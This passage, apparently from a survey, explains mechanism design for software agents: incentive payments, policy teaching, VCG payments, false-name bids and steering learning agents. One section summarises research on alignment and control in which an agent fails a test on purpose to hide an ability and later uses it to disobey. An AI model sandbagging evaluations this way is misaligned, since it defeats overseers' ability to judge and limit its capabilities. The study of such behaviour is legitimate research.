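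The police chief then makes two offers. A robber who confesses while the other testifies gets two years off. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent goes free and receives a reward worth as much as avoiding one year in prison. Confessing is now the dominant strategy, so both confess. Neither offer applies when both confess, so each robber serves the full four years, for a total of eight years instead of six, and the police give up nothing.

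This follows from the formula. Mutual confession was already an equilibrium, since neither robber can reduce his sentence once the other has confessed, so it costs nothing to secure. A robber who sees through the plan still cannot protect himself by refusing to confess, because confessing remains at least as good for him whatever the other does, so the two would need to coordinate. Owners whose agents take the best available offer would be open to the same trick, for instance from a competitor who wants their joint venture to fail.

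If a malicious scheme involves payments, Eidenbenz and colleagues subtract them twice, because the designer loses the money and the players it wants to harm gain it. They also show that promises have no leverage in games where every outcome has the same total payoff, whether the designer wants to help or harm the players.

### A designer who is also a player

Game theorists call it *internal implementation* when the party making the promises also plays the game. In the two-provider game, the first agent could promise to pay the second 5 if both choose slow. Slow is then dominant for the second agent, because it yields 4 rather than 3 if the first agent chooses fast, and 7 rather than 6 if the first agent chooses slow. The first agent chooses fast and gets 6, and it owes nothing because only the second agent chose slow. The second agent could have secured the fast provider with a similar promise,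 so each has reason to commit first.

The prisoner's dilemma turns out worse when the promise comes from an insider. If the row player promises the column player slightly more than 1 for cooperating, the column player cooperates. The row player then defects, earns 3, and keeps slightly less than 2 after the payment, compared with 1 under mutual defection. The joint payoff is 3, below the 4 available from mutual cooperation.

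The row player has no reason to pay for mutual cooperation instead. It would have to give the column player at least 1 when both cooperate, leaving itself with at most 1, which it could get without promising anything. So a designer who also plays the game may not aim for the outcome that a neutral designer would choose.

### What the designer has to compute and know

Calculating what one chosen outcome would cost the designer is easy. A game with 20 players and two actions each has more than a million outcomes, but the formula uses only 40 payoffs, two for each player. The designer needs only an upper limit on what players could gain to set the promised payments that never come due.

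Finding the cheapest way to reach any of several acceptable outcomes is much harder. Monderer and Tennenholtz tried to prove this by turning logic puzzles into games that a designer could solve at a cost of 2 exactly when the puzzle had a solution. Eidenbenz and colleagues found that some puzzles without a solution also produce games with a cost of 2, so the proof fails, and they could not repair it. They also found that a fast algorithm in the original paper for a related problem sometimes overpays. In their counterexample, it costs 5 when 3 is enough.

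Deng, Tang and Zheng (2016) settled the question with new proofs in *Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation*. The problem is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every large case. This holds for games with six players, and for games with two if a random mixture of actions can count as dominating another action. The result limits designers who want the cheapest of many acceptable outcomes, but not those with a single target.

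Private information is a more serious obstacle, because there may be no payment large enough to overcome it. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, a player chooses up or down and has one of two types, known only to that player. When the other player chooses left, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Up | Down | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type s** | 0 | 7 | Up |
| **Type t** | 5 | 4 | Down |

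The designer sees only the action, so it must promise both types the same payments, x for up and y for down. Type s chooses up only if x ≥ 7 + y, and type t chooses down only if 4 + y ≥ 5 + x. No promises satisfy both conditions, because x − y would have to be at least 7 and at most −1. The behaviour the designer wants was already an equilibrium, so a designer who knew the player's type could have obtained it without paying anything. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the designer again pays nothing in certain auctions where honest bidding is a dominant strategy.

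Software agents may be easier to observe than people. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention an administrator who runs algorithms that users submit and can read but not alter them. This administrator can make payments depend on how a program randomises as well as on the action it takes. But reading a program does not reveal what its owner wants, particularly if the owner has a reason to hide it.

### Paying for a sequence of decisions

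In k-implementation, every player acts once. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, study *policy teaching*, in which a designer pays a single agent that makes a long series of decisions. As in Wei and colleagues' model, the designer adds a non-negative payment, here Δ(s), to the agent's own reward R(s) in each state s. A cap limits the designer's expected discounted total payment.

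Suppose a child leaving school can go to the park, one step away, and stay there for a reward of 1 per step, or go home, two steps away, for a single reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.7, the park is worth 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + … ≈ 2.33, and home is worth 0.49 × 2 = 0.98. If a parent adds a payment Δ at home, the child prefers home when 0.49 × (2 + Δ) exceeds 2.33, so Δ must be more than about 2.76. Discounted back to the start, that is about 1.35, the value the child would otherwise lose by choosing home over the park. The parent has to make this payment because there is no second player, so the parent can't make it depend on another player doing something that never happens.

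With many states, the designer has to make the target policy better than every alternative in every state at once. Let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the target policy π, and P_a the same table for an agent that always takes action a. The requirement is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹(R + Δ) ≥ ε

for every action a, leaving out the states where a is already the target action. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹(R + Δ) lists the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows π. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a gives the amount by which the agent's next state is better, on average, if it follows π than if it takes a. The small positive number ε rules out ties.

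Each of these conditions is linear in Δ, and so is the expected discounted payment. Finding the cheapest incentive is therefore a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of conditions.

Some policies cannot be induced by paying an agent for the states it is in, however large the payments. Zhang and Parkes describe an agent that can stay in either of two states or move to the other. For the agent to strictly prefer staying in whichever state it is in, each state would have to be worth more than the other, which is impossible. The designer can avoid this problem by paying for actions instead of states.

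### Choosing which policy to pay for

Often the designer has no particular policy in mind and wants the best result its budget can buy. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, prove that this problem is NP-hard. Their proof uses an agent that passes a row of items and decides whether to carry each one. Each item carried has some value to the designer, but the designer must offset the burden of carrying it.

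The designer is then solving the knapsack problem. For example, the designer might have a budget of 10 and a choice of three items, one that costs 6 and is worth 9, and two that each cost 5 and are worth 7. The first item offers the most value per unit of cost, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others. The best choice is the other two, which are worth 14 together.

Zhang and Parkes solve moderately sized problems exactly with a *mixed integer program*. This is like a linear program but also has yes-or-no variables, here one for each action in each state. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states took four to seven minutes. A problem with 20 states and five actions has about 95 trillion possible policies. Faster computers help, but the solving time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of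 states.

Influencing several agents is harder still when the designer must offer them all the same incentive, as a website does with its visitors. Dufton and Larson (2009), in *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, show that the linear program for teaching one policy to all the agents is no larger than the one for a single agent, because for each state and action the designer keeps only the constraint from the agent that is hardest to persuade.

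There may be no single incentive within the budget that works for every agent, in which case Dufton and Larson look for the largest group that the designer can teach. Offering all agents the same incentive also raises the cost. If three agents would need payments of 1, 2 and 5, separate offers cost 8 in total, but a shared offer costs 15 because it pays each of them 5.

Dufton and Larson's agents do not affect one another, so these results do not deal with social dilemmas. K-implementation covers interacting players, but only for one round of decisions.

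### Learning what the agent wants from trial offers

An outside designer rarely knows the agent's reward function. Watching the agent helps, because its choices rule out any reward function that would have made another policy better. But many reward functions remain possible, and they can require very different payments. For example, a shopper who does not buy a car might have needed a discount of $50 to buy it, or one of $5,000.

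Zhang and Parkes use trial incentives to narrow down the agent's possible reward functions. The designer picks a reward function that fits everything the agent has done so far, and offers an incentive that would produce the target policy if the guess were right. If the agent adopts the target policy, the designer stops. Otherwise, the guess was wrong, and the agent's response also rules out other reward functions. The designer then guesses again from those that remain, and gives up if none of them would let it produce the target policy within its budget.

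The number of trials depends on how the designer guesses. If the designer always picks the centre of the remaining set, each failed trial removes at least 1/e of the set's volume, or about 37%. Ten failures leave at most about 1% of the original volume. The exact centre is hard to compute, so Zhang and Parkes also give a method that approximates it by random sampling, and a simpler rule for finding guesses well inside the set.

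Their experiments on choosing the best policy used a simulated child walking home across a small grid, with a park on the way. The budget was usually too small to make the child skip the park, but large enough to get the child home after a visit. The best guessing rule needed fewer than seven rounds on average at every problem size, based on ten random cases per size. In a simulated advertising network, an advertiser tried to get a publisher to arrange a website's links in a particular way. This took about ten rounds on average in problems with up to 100 states.

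These numbers are encouraging, but the simulated agents planned perfectly, never changed their preferences and took each offer at face value. The count of rounds also leaves out what the designer spends on the trials. When the reward is unknown, the method for teaching a given policy can end with any incentive that works and fits the budget, so the designer may keep overpaying after the trials end.

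Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, extend the method to designers who observe only part of the agent's behaviour. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, look for low-cost reward changes under which the designer would accept even an approximately optimal policy.

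A designer can also vary other parts of an agent's surroundings between trials, such as the layout of a website or the speed of a network link. Zhang, Chen and Parkes apply the same procedure to these changes in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, and call the general problem *environment design*. In mechanism design, a central party typically collects reports and then decides the outcome, whereas an environment designer infers what it needs to know from the agent's behaviour and leaves the decisions to the agent.

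### Owners who hold out for more

An owner who understands the trials has a reason to distort them. In the example of the walk home, the parent needs to pay just over 1.35. If the child ignores an offer of 1.5 and goes to the park anyway, the parent will conclude that the child likes the park more than it does and offer more next time. An owner could instruct a software agent to do the same, much as the owners in Kolumbus and Nisan's study gave their agents false figures.

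Zhang and Parkes mostly assume this away. Their agent is "myopically rational", meaning it responds to the current offer without considering how its response will affect later ones. They acknowledge that the work on choosing the best policy does not handle strategic agents.

Zhang and colleagues have a result for the special case where the designer cares only about getting the target behaviour and the agent prefers any of the designer's offers to none. The agent may still try to influence what it is offered, but if it holds out for too long, the designer will stop making offers. An agent that puts enough weight on future payments therefore does best by eventually behaving as the designer wants.

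This result guarantees the behaviour but not how much the designer pays for it. A patient owner could still hold out for an offer close to the designer's limit. The problem is worse if many agents share one incentive, because an owner who successfully pretends to be the hardest to persuade raises the payment to every agent.

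## Getting owners to report truthfully, and what that costs

A designer can also ask owners what they want instead of inferring it from their responses to trial offers. But owners know their answers affect what they receive. Suppose a task is worth 12 to the designer, and an owner's agent can do it at a cost of either 2 or 6, with equal probability. Only the owner knows which. If the designer promises to pay whatever cost the owner reports, the owner will report 6 even when the cost is 2.

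The designer could offer 6, which leaves it with 6. It could also offer 2, which leaves it with 10 if the owner's cost is 2 and nothing if the cost is 6, or 5 on average. A designer who knew the cost would pay 4 on average and keep 8, so a designer who doesn't know it loses at least 2 on average. If the designer offers 6, the lost money goes to low-cost owners, who each make a profit of 4 because they could have claimed high costs. Economists call this profit an *information rent*.

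A designer can also make false claims less attractive, but this restricts owners whose claims are true. *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* gives the example of companies that claim it would be expensive to cut their emissions. The regulator must hold these companies to a low level of activity, because otherwise every company would make the same claim. Companies that really have high costs then produce less than they would if the regulator could see their costs.

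### The revelation principle

A cleverer procedure, such as several rounds of bargaining, cannot avoid these drawbacks. By the *revelation principle*, for any equilibrium of any mechanism there is a *direct mechanism*, in which owners simply report their private information. Reporting truthfully is an equilibrium of this direct mechanism and leads to the same outcomes and payments.

This is true because the designer can replace any bargaining game with a program that asks each owner for its cost and then plays the equilibrium strategy of an owner with that cost. If an owner with a cost of 2 could gain by reporting 6, it could also have gained in the original game by bargaining like an owner with a cost of 6, so its original strategy would not have been an equilibrium strategy.

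*Popular information*, the Nobel Prize organisation's introduction to mechanism design, traces the first version of the revelation principle to Gibbard in 1973. It says researchers use the principle by first finding the best direct mechanism, which is often straightforward, and then translating it back into a more realistic institution.

The principle narrows the designer's search, but using it literally takes a lot of information. Dube (2026) points out in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* that somebody must compute the equilibrium, know the probabilities and payoffs behind it, and run the program honestly. Owners also need a way to communicate everything relevant about themselves.

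### Charging owners for their effect on others

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. The designer asks every owner for its value for each option and chooses the option x* with the highest total. Owner i then pays

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*),

where vⱼ(x) is the value that owner j reports for option x. The first sum is the most that the other owners could have had without owner i, and the second is what they get with owner i taking part. Each owner therefore pays for the loss it causes the others.

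Suppose a designer must choose between options X and Y for three owners. X is worth 5 more than Y to owner A, 4 more to owner B and 7 less to owner C. The total is +2, so the designer chooses X.

| Owner | Value of X | Others' total for X | Choice without this owner | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | +5 | −3 | Y | 3 |
| **B** | +4 | −2 | Y | 2 |
| **C** | −7 | +9 | X | 0 |

Owner A's report determines whether the designer chooses X, but not the price A pays for X, which is 3. A wants X at that price if X is worth more than 3 to A, and a truthful report produces X in exactly those cases. Owner C could block X by reporting −10, but C would then have to pay the 9 that A and B lose, which is more than the 7 C loses if the designer chooses X.

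The rule relies on payments. Without them, if owners choose among three or more options and can rank them in any order, the only rules that always make truthful voting a dominant strategy let one voter dictate the result. This is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) discusses as a limit on mechanism design.

### Why the designer cannot just return the money

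A and B pay 5 in total, and the designer may have no use for the money. If it returns an equal share, about 1.67, to each owner, A can gain by reporting 3.1 instead of 5. The designer still chooses X and A still pays 3, but B's payment rises from 2 to 3.9, because B pays 7 minus whatever A reports. Total payments rise to 6.9 and A's share to 2.3. If B also underreports, giving 2.1, the reported values sum to −1.8 and the designer wrongly chooses Y.

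A refund keeps reports truthful only if an owner's share does not depend on its own report. Green and Laffont proved in the 1970s that no such refund formula can return exactly what the VCG rule collects for every combination of values. They also showed that, if owners may have any values, every efficient rule that makes truthfulness a dominant strategy is a VCG payment plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. The designer therefore has to let some money leave the group, or sometimes add money of its own.

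The problem gets worse if owners can refuse to participate. Owner C loses 7 in the example, so if C could veto X by staying out, the designer would have to compensate it. Paying C whatever loss it reports would give it a reason to exaggerate. The designer can keep C truthful by paying it 9, the largest loss C could have reported without changing the decision.

C then gains 2, as do A and B, so the designer has given each of the three owners the entire net benefit of choosing X. The designer pays 9 and collects 5, leaving it short by 4.

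D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that payments can balance exactly if truthful reporting only has to be each owner's best choice on average, assuming the others are also truthful. Their method requires the designer to know how likely each value is, and some owners may expect to lose by joining.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one seller and one buyer whose private values for an item are independent and have overlapping ranges. They proved that no mechanism can meet four conditions at once: the two trade whenever the buyer values the item more, truthful reporting is an equilibrium, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outside money is needed.

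Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under the VCG rule with participation, the buyer pays c and the seller receives v whenever v is greater than c. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.3, the designer collects 0.3, pays 0.8 and loses 0.5. Its loss always equals the gain from trade, v − c. A gap of size d between v and c has density 1 − d, so the expected loss is

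∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

No other efficient scheme that satisfies the truthfulness and participation conditions needs a smaller subsidy on average. The designer can avoid the subsidy by giving up some trades.

| Scheme | Average gain from trade | Average subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| **VCG with participation** | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 1/6 |
| **Trade only if v exceeds c by at least ¼** | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | 0 |
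| **Fixed price of ½** | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0 |

A fixed price achieves three quarters of the possible gains from trade, and neither side can manipulate it. Full efficiency adds only 1/24 to those gains and requires a subsidy of 1/6, so it is worthwhile only if λ, the waste from raising each unit of money, is below ¼.

### One owner posing as several

The VCG rule assumes that each report comes from a different owner. Suppose owner C registers two agents and each reports −10 for X. The reported total is 5 + 4 − 20 = −11, so the designer chooses Y. If either agent had stayed out, the total would have been −1 and the designer would still have chosen Y. Neither agent alone changes the choice, so C blocks X without paying anything.

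*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies this kind of fraud in auctions of several goods. In the paper's example, one bidder values each of two goods at 7, or 14 for both. A rival will pay 12 for the pair but nothing for either one alone. If the first bidder uses its own name, it wins both goods and pays 12. If it instead bids 7 for each good under a separate name, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, for a total of 10.

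Yokoo and colleagues prove that no efficient auction can prevent this in general. The numbers above illustrate their argument. Suppose two real bidders each want one good at 7, against the same rival. Either could report just over 5 and still win, so a truthful auction can charge each of them at most about 5. A single bidder who wants both goods can imitate these two bidders, so the auction cannot charge it more than about 10 without making false names profitable. But then a bidder who values each good at 5.5 would claim to value each at 7 and get both for about 10. This bidder values the two goods at only 11 together, less than the rival does, so the rival should have won.

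Yokoo and colleagues show that bidders can't gain by using false names under the VCG rule if the goods are substitutes for every bidder. This condition holds, for instance, when the units are identical and no bidder values an additional unit more than the previous one. The rival in Yokoo and colleagues' example breaks the condition, because the first good is worth nothing to it and the second is worth 12. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (2026) proves that, in a class of auctions where bidders have budgets, bidding under one identity is at least as good as splitting a bid among several.

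A designer could charge for each identity, but would need to know how much an extra one is worth. A fee above 2 would deter the bidder in the auction, but owner C would pay up to 7 to block X. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) notes that digital identities currently cost almost nothing to create. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only around 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

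### Owners who mislead their own agents

A truthful mechanism gives whoever submits the report a reason to be honest with the auctioneer. But when a learning agent submits the report, its owner may still gain by giving the agent false figures.

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows this with the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This is the VCG rule for a single item, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Suppose two owners value an item at 0.4 and 0.5, and their agents bid for such items repeatedly. If both owners tell their agents the truth, the owner who values the item at 0.4 always loses.

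If that owner instead tells its agent that the item is worth 1, the agent wins almost every auction at an average price of about 0.27, and the owner makes a profit of about 0.13 each time. The price is low because the rival's agent loses no matter what it bids. Every bid up to 0.5 earns it nothing, so it has no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1, and its bids stay spread over the whole range.

The auction now gives the item to the wrong owner. The seller also receives well below the 0.4 it would have received if both owners had bid their true values directly. The dominant strategy still exists, but the agents do not learn to play it. Kolumbus and Nisan note that agents would reach it if they all bid at random for long enough before they began to learn.

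In first-price auctions, by contrast, owners can have no reason to misreport their values to their learning agents. The winner pays its own bid, so bidders normally have a reason to bid below their true value, but a learning agent can work out how far below. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two agents rarely repeat actions that have done badly, and their bidding settles down, the owner with the higher value wins and pays about the lower value. For the owners, this is equivalent to a second-price auction, so neither gains by misreporting to its agent.

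This result does not cover every no-regret learner. Suppose two owners each value an item at 1, and their agents always submit equal bids, cycling through 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Neither agent could have done better with any fixed bid, but the seller receives less than 0.46 on average instead of 1. Misreporting also reappears in auctions of two advertising slots. In one such auction, the seller gets 31% of the total value when owners tell their agents the truth and 11% when they misreport strategically.

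The harm misreporting does to the owners themselves depends on the game. In the earlier production example, both firms ended up worse off. In games like matching pennies, where the players' interests are opposed, Kolumbus and Nisan find that each owner can often gain by being the only one to misreport, but that once both have adjusted to each other, they return to the payoffs they would get by reporting truthfully.

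Dube offers a more general test. An owner can change its agent's action only by changing its report to the agent. The most it can gain by lying is therefore the value to the owner of the best action any report could induce, minus the value of the action a truthful report induces. Dube calls this difference *within-range regret*.

If an agent always bids the value its owner reports, the owner has no reason to lie in a second-price auction, because bidding the true value is already the best strategy. In a first-price auction, the owner can gain by underreporting. For example, the owner's value might be 0.8, with the competing bid equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A truthful report wins with probability 0.8 but earns no profit, because the owner pays 0.8 for each win. A report of 0.4 wins with probability 0.4 and earns 0.4 per win, for an average profit of 0.16. This calculation holds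 the distribution of competing bids fixed, so an owner facing a learning rival would also have to consider how the rival will respond.

Safety limits on agents can create the same problem. If an operator caps bids at 40% of the reported value when the best bid is 50%, owners can restore the best bid by overstating their values by 25%. Dube imposed such a cap on language models from five providers, and in every case an owner could have gained by inflating its report.

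A designer who uses a second-price auction can protect the auction's guarantee of truthful bidding by offering owners a simple agent that bids whatever value they enter, but cannot stop them from bringing a different agent. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* finds that some language models bid truthfully in a VCG auction and others do not, so truthful bidding also depends on which model an agent uses.

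### Agents with hidden preferences and hidden abilities

So far we have assumed that the designer knows what each agent can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, September 2026) drops this assumption. Each agent sends the designer a report, which might be its score on a test, and the designer responds with a recommended action and a schedule of rewards.

The main difference from ordinary mechanism design is that an agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but cannot fake one it lacks. Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove that the revelation principle still holds with this restriction, so the designer need only consider mechanisms in which agents report honestly and then follow the recommendation. The designer must also deter agents from combining misreporting with disobedience, for instance by hiding an ability during testing and then using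 it to disobey.

One of their models shows when testing helps. The right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent can see it. The agent wants to spend b more than that amount, where b is its bias. A designer who knew the bias would set a spending limit of 1 − b, which is 0.9 for an agent with a bias of 0.1 and 0.7 for one with a bias of 0.3.

If the less capable agent has the larger bias, the designer can use these limits, because that agent would like the limit of 0.9 but cannot pass the test for it. If the more capable agent has the larger bias, it will fail the test on purpose to get the looser limit. The designer then does best to ignore the test and give both agents the same limit, which is about 0.78 if they are equally common.

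The assumption that nobody can fake an ability may fail when agents have separate owners, because an owner could have a stronger model take the test and then deploy a weaker one. The designer would have to verify that the agent it tested is the one that later acts.

### Scoring agents against each other

With several agents, the designer can use each one's report to check the others. Bergemann, Koh and Morris give an example with two agents and two equally likely states, good and bad. In the good state, both agents see a high signal. In the bad state, one agent, picked at random, sees a high signal and the other sees a low one. The designer wants both agents to act in the good state and neither to act in the bad one, but each agent always prefers to act.

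An agent with a high signal believes that the other also has one with probability ⅔. An agent with a low signal is certain that the other has a high one. The designer treats an agent's report as a prediction of the other's report and scores it with the formula

score = 2 × (probability given to what the other reported) − (sum of the squared probabilities).

| | Other reports high | Other reports low |
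|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports high** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports low** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is truthful, an agent with a high signal expects a score of 5/9 from reporting high and 1/3 from reporting low. An agent with a low signal expects 1 from reporting low and 7/9 from reporting high. Telling the truth is better by 2/9 in both cases. To remove any reason to lie or disobey, the designer multiplies the scores by a number Λ, subtracts the benefit an agent gets from acting, and prohibits any action it has not recommended.

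Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove that this works for any outcome the agents can carry out, provided that any two types of an agent hold different beliefs about the other agents. The designer needs Λ ≥ M/δ, where δ is the smallest squared distance between two such sets of beliefs and M bounds what an agent can gain, apart from the score, by posing as another type.

The result makes truthful reporting an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one. In the example, there is another equilibrium in which one agent reports high and the other reports low, whatever they see. Neither agent ever acts, so the designer gets the wrong outcome in the good state.

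False names are another danger. One owner could use them to enter both agents, always report "high" for each, and get a combined score of 14/9, while truthful reports would average 12/9.

### What peer scoring costs in money

Bergemann, Koh and Morris assume that rewards are free and unbounded. This is reasonable for a developer who adjusts a training signal, but independent owners want money. Suppose one type of owner believes there is a 50% chance that the other owner will report high, and a second type believes the chance is 55%. Each type could gain $100 by posing as the other type. Their beliefs differ by 0.05 on each of the two possible reports, so δ = 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and Λ must be at least $100/0.005 = $20,000.

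The designer can reduce the average payment by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. If it subtracts $10,000, owners who report 50% always receive zero. Owners who report 55% receive $1,900 if the other owner reports high and lose $2,100 if the other owner reports low. Their average gain is only $100, and they have a 45% chance of losing money. Many owners would refuse this bet, and some could not pay if they lost.

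If the designer can never charge the owners, the cheapest scheme pays $2,100 to an owner who reports 50% when the other owner reports low, and $1,900 to an owner who reports 55% when the other owner reports high. The average payment is about $1,050 per owner, to remove a $100 incentive to misreport. If the two beliefs differed by only one percentage point, the average would be about $5,000. Peer scoring is therefore affordable only when owners' private information gives them clearly different expectations about each other.

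The unlimited penalty for disobedience is easier to replace. A platform that controls permissions can block the actions it has not recommended.

Another of their mechanisms requires no reports, but the designer must know how the agents' biases are related. Suppose two agents should each choose the correct number, but one prefers to be 0.2 too high and the other 0.2 too low. Each agent's loss is the squared distance from its preferred number. If the designer charges each agent 4.5 times the squared difference between their choices, their errors shrink to 0.02. Each agent is then about 0.04 worse off than if it had chosen freely, with 0.007 coming from the charge and the rest from moving away from its preferred number. Independent owners would want at least that total in compensation before joining.

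### Learning to set truthful payments

Peer scoring also requires the designer to know what each type believes about the others. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a designer who starts without this knowledge. The designer asks several agents to label a long series of images and never learns the correct labels. Looking at an image takes effort, so an agent may prefer to guess.

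A designer who starts with the wrong payments may encourage lying, and the lies then corrupt the data needed to correct those payments. Han and colleagues avoid this by having the designer keep a set of beliefs that the agents could plausibly hold. In each round, the designer looks for the lowest payments that make honest work the best choice under every belief in the set. As reports accumulate, the set shrinks and the designer can pay less.

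Over T rounds with N agents, the cost exceeds that of a designer who knew the beliefs from the start by an amount that grows roughly in proportion to N√T. With 100 times as many rounds, the total excess is about 10 times as large, so the average excess per round falls to about a tenth. Han and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better in the worst case.

Their agents care only about the current round, however, so the guarantee does not cover owners who lie early on to raise later payments.

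*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) allows for this kind of planning, but with only one agent. The agent has private information that changes from round to round, takes actions the designer cannot see, and values later rewards less than earlier ones. The designer sees only the agent's reports and the designer's own results. The designer delays its responses to the reports, so that any benefit from misleading it arrives later and is worth less to the agent.

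With a discount factor of 0.9, a future gain of 100 is worth less than 1 today if the agent has to wait 44 rounds for it. The agent is therefore worse off if it loses 1 immediately by lying to get that gain. Once the agent has little reason to manipulate future offers, the designer can learn its preferences through tests similar to a binary search. The designer's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T.

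The delay has to be longer for more patient owners. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same gain takes 459 rounds to lose as much of its value.

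## Steering agents while they learn

Many software agents learn which actions work best by trying them over thousands of rounds, whereas k-implementation assumes that agents choose a dominant strategy at once. A designer has to pay such learners some of the promised money, but can spread the payments over time and adjust them as the agents learn. *Steering* means paying agents while they learn so that they settle on an equilibrium the designer has chosen.

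### Regret and the steering problem

An agent's *regret* after T rounds is what it would have earned by playing the best single strategy in every round, minus what it actually earned. Both totals include the designer's payments, and the comparison holds the other agents' actions fixed. If an agent earned 180 over 100 rounds and would have earned 200 with the best single strategy, its regret is 20, or 0.2 per round. A no-regret learner's average regret approaches zero as T grows. With standard learning programs, total regret grows roughly as √T, so average regret falls from about 0.1 after 100 rounds to 0.01 after 10,000.

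*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) defines the steering problem. The designer knows the game, in which payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and an upper limit on the agents' regret. It picks a target equilibrium and offers non-negative payments in every round. The designer succeeds if its average payment and the gap between the agents' play and the target both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

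The only assumption about the agents is that their regret is limited. They may use different learning programs and incur the permitted regret in whatever way is worst for the designer.

### Why the total payment has to keep growing

No fixed budget is enough to steer the agents if the game goes on for long enough. Suppose a designer wants two agents to choose B. They get 1 each if both choose B, ½ each if both choose A, and nothing if they choose differently. An agent that switches from A to B alone gives up ½, so both might keep choosing A unless the designer offers one of them more than ½ to switch. The agents can then pick a combination that triggers the payment, collect the money and go back to A.

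A designer with a total budget of 50 can afford this at most 100 times. In the proof by Zhang and colleagues, the agents spend the first 50² = 2,500 rounds playing an equilibrium of whatever game the designer sets up, which leaves room in their regret limit for those 100 later rounds. They choose A in all the remaining rounds, which is at least 99.7% of the time over a million rounds.

Ordinary learners would probably be easier to steer, because once both agents choose B, neither gains by leaving, so they would tend to stay. The proof shows only that assuming limited regret is not enough to guarantee this.

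### Making the target strictly dominant

If the total payment is allowed to grow, a simple rule works in games where each agent chooses one action per round. An agent that plays its target action receives a small bonus α, plus an extra 1 if any other agent departs from the target. An agent that departs from the target receives nothing.

For example, dividing the payoffs of the earlier stag hunt by 4 gives two hunters 1 each, a forager ¾ and a lone hunter 0. With α = 0.1, hunting yields 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 alongside another hunter and 0 + 1.1 = 1.1 alongside a forager, compared with ¾ for foraging.

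In any such game, the rule makes each agent's target action better than every alternative by at least α. If the other agents play their target actions, the agent's own target action is already a best response, because the target is an equilibrium, and α makes it strictly better than the alternatives. If another agent deviates, the extra 1 covers the most that the agent could lose by playing its target action.

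Every departure therefore adds at least α to an agent's regret. If ε is the average regret per round, summed over all the agents, there can be at most ε/α departures per round on average. Each agent receives at most α in every round, plus 1 in the rounds when another agent departs, so its average payment is at most

α + ε/α.

A larger bonus ends departures sooner but costs more in every round. The sum of payments and departures is smallest, at 2√ε, when α = √ε. Since ε typically shrinks like T^(−1/2), payments and departures both shrink like T^(−1/4).

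Suppose two agents each have a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds. Then ε is 0.02 and the best α is about 0.14. The agents depart at most 0.14 times per round on average, and each receives at most 0.28 per round.

This is consistent with the zero cost of implementing an equilibrium in k-implementation, because the designer pays the extra 1 only while the agents explore. Learners may also settle on an action that is exactly as good as the target, so the designer has to add the bonus. As the agents stop exploring, the cost per round approaches zero, but the total over T rounds still grows like T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the total is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and a million after 100 million rounds.

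### What the designer can observe

Many games involve several moves per round, so an agent's strategy includes what it would have done in situations that never came up. How quickly the designer can steer agents depends on whether it can see these plans and whether it knows the target in advance. The table gives the rates that Zhang and colleagues prove and the average payment per round they imply, ignoring constants that depend on the game.

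| What the designer sees and knows | Rate | After 10,000 rounds | After 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full strategies, target known** | T^(−1/4) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| **Full strategies, target computed during steering** | T^(−1/6) | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| **Only the moves played, target known** | T^(−1/8) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Halving the average payment takes 16 times as many rounds at the first rate and 256 times as many at the last. For the remaining combination, in which the designer sees only the moves played and must also compute the target, a method existed only for games with one action per round.

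A designer who sees agents' full strategies can compensate each agent for exactly what it loses when others deviate from the intended play, and never has to pay an agent more than 3 per round. Zhang and colleagues use an n-player stag hunt to show that no fixed cap on payments works for all games if the designer sees only the moves played.

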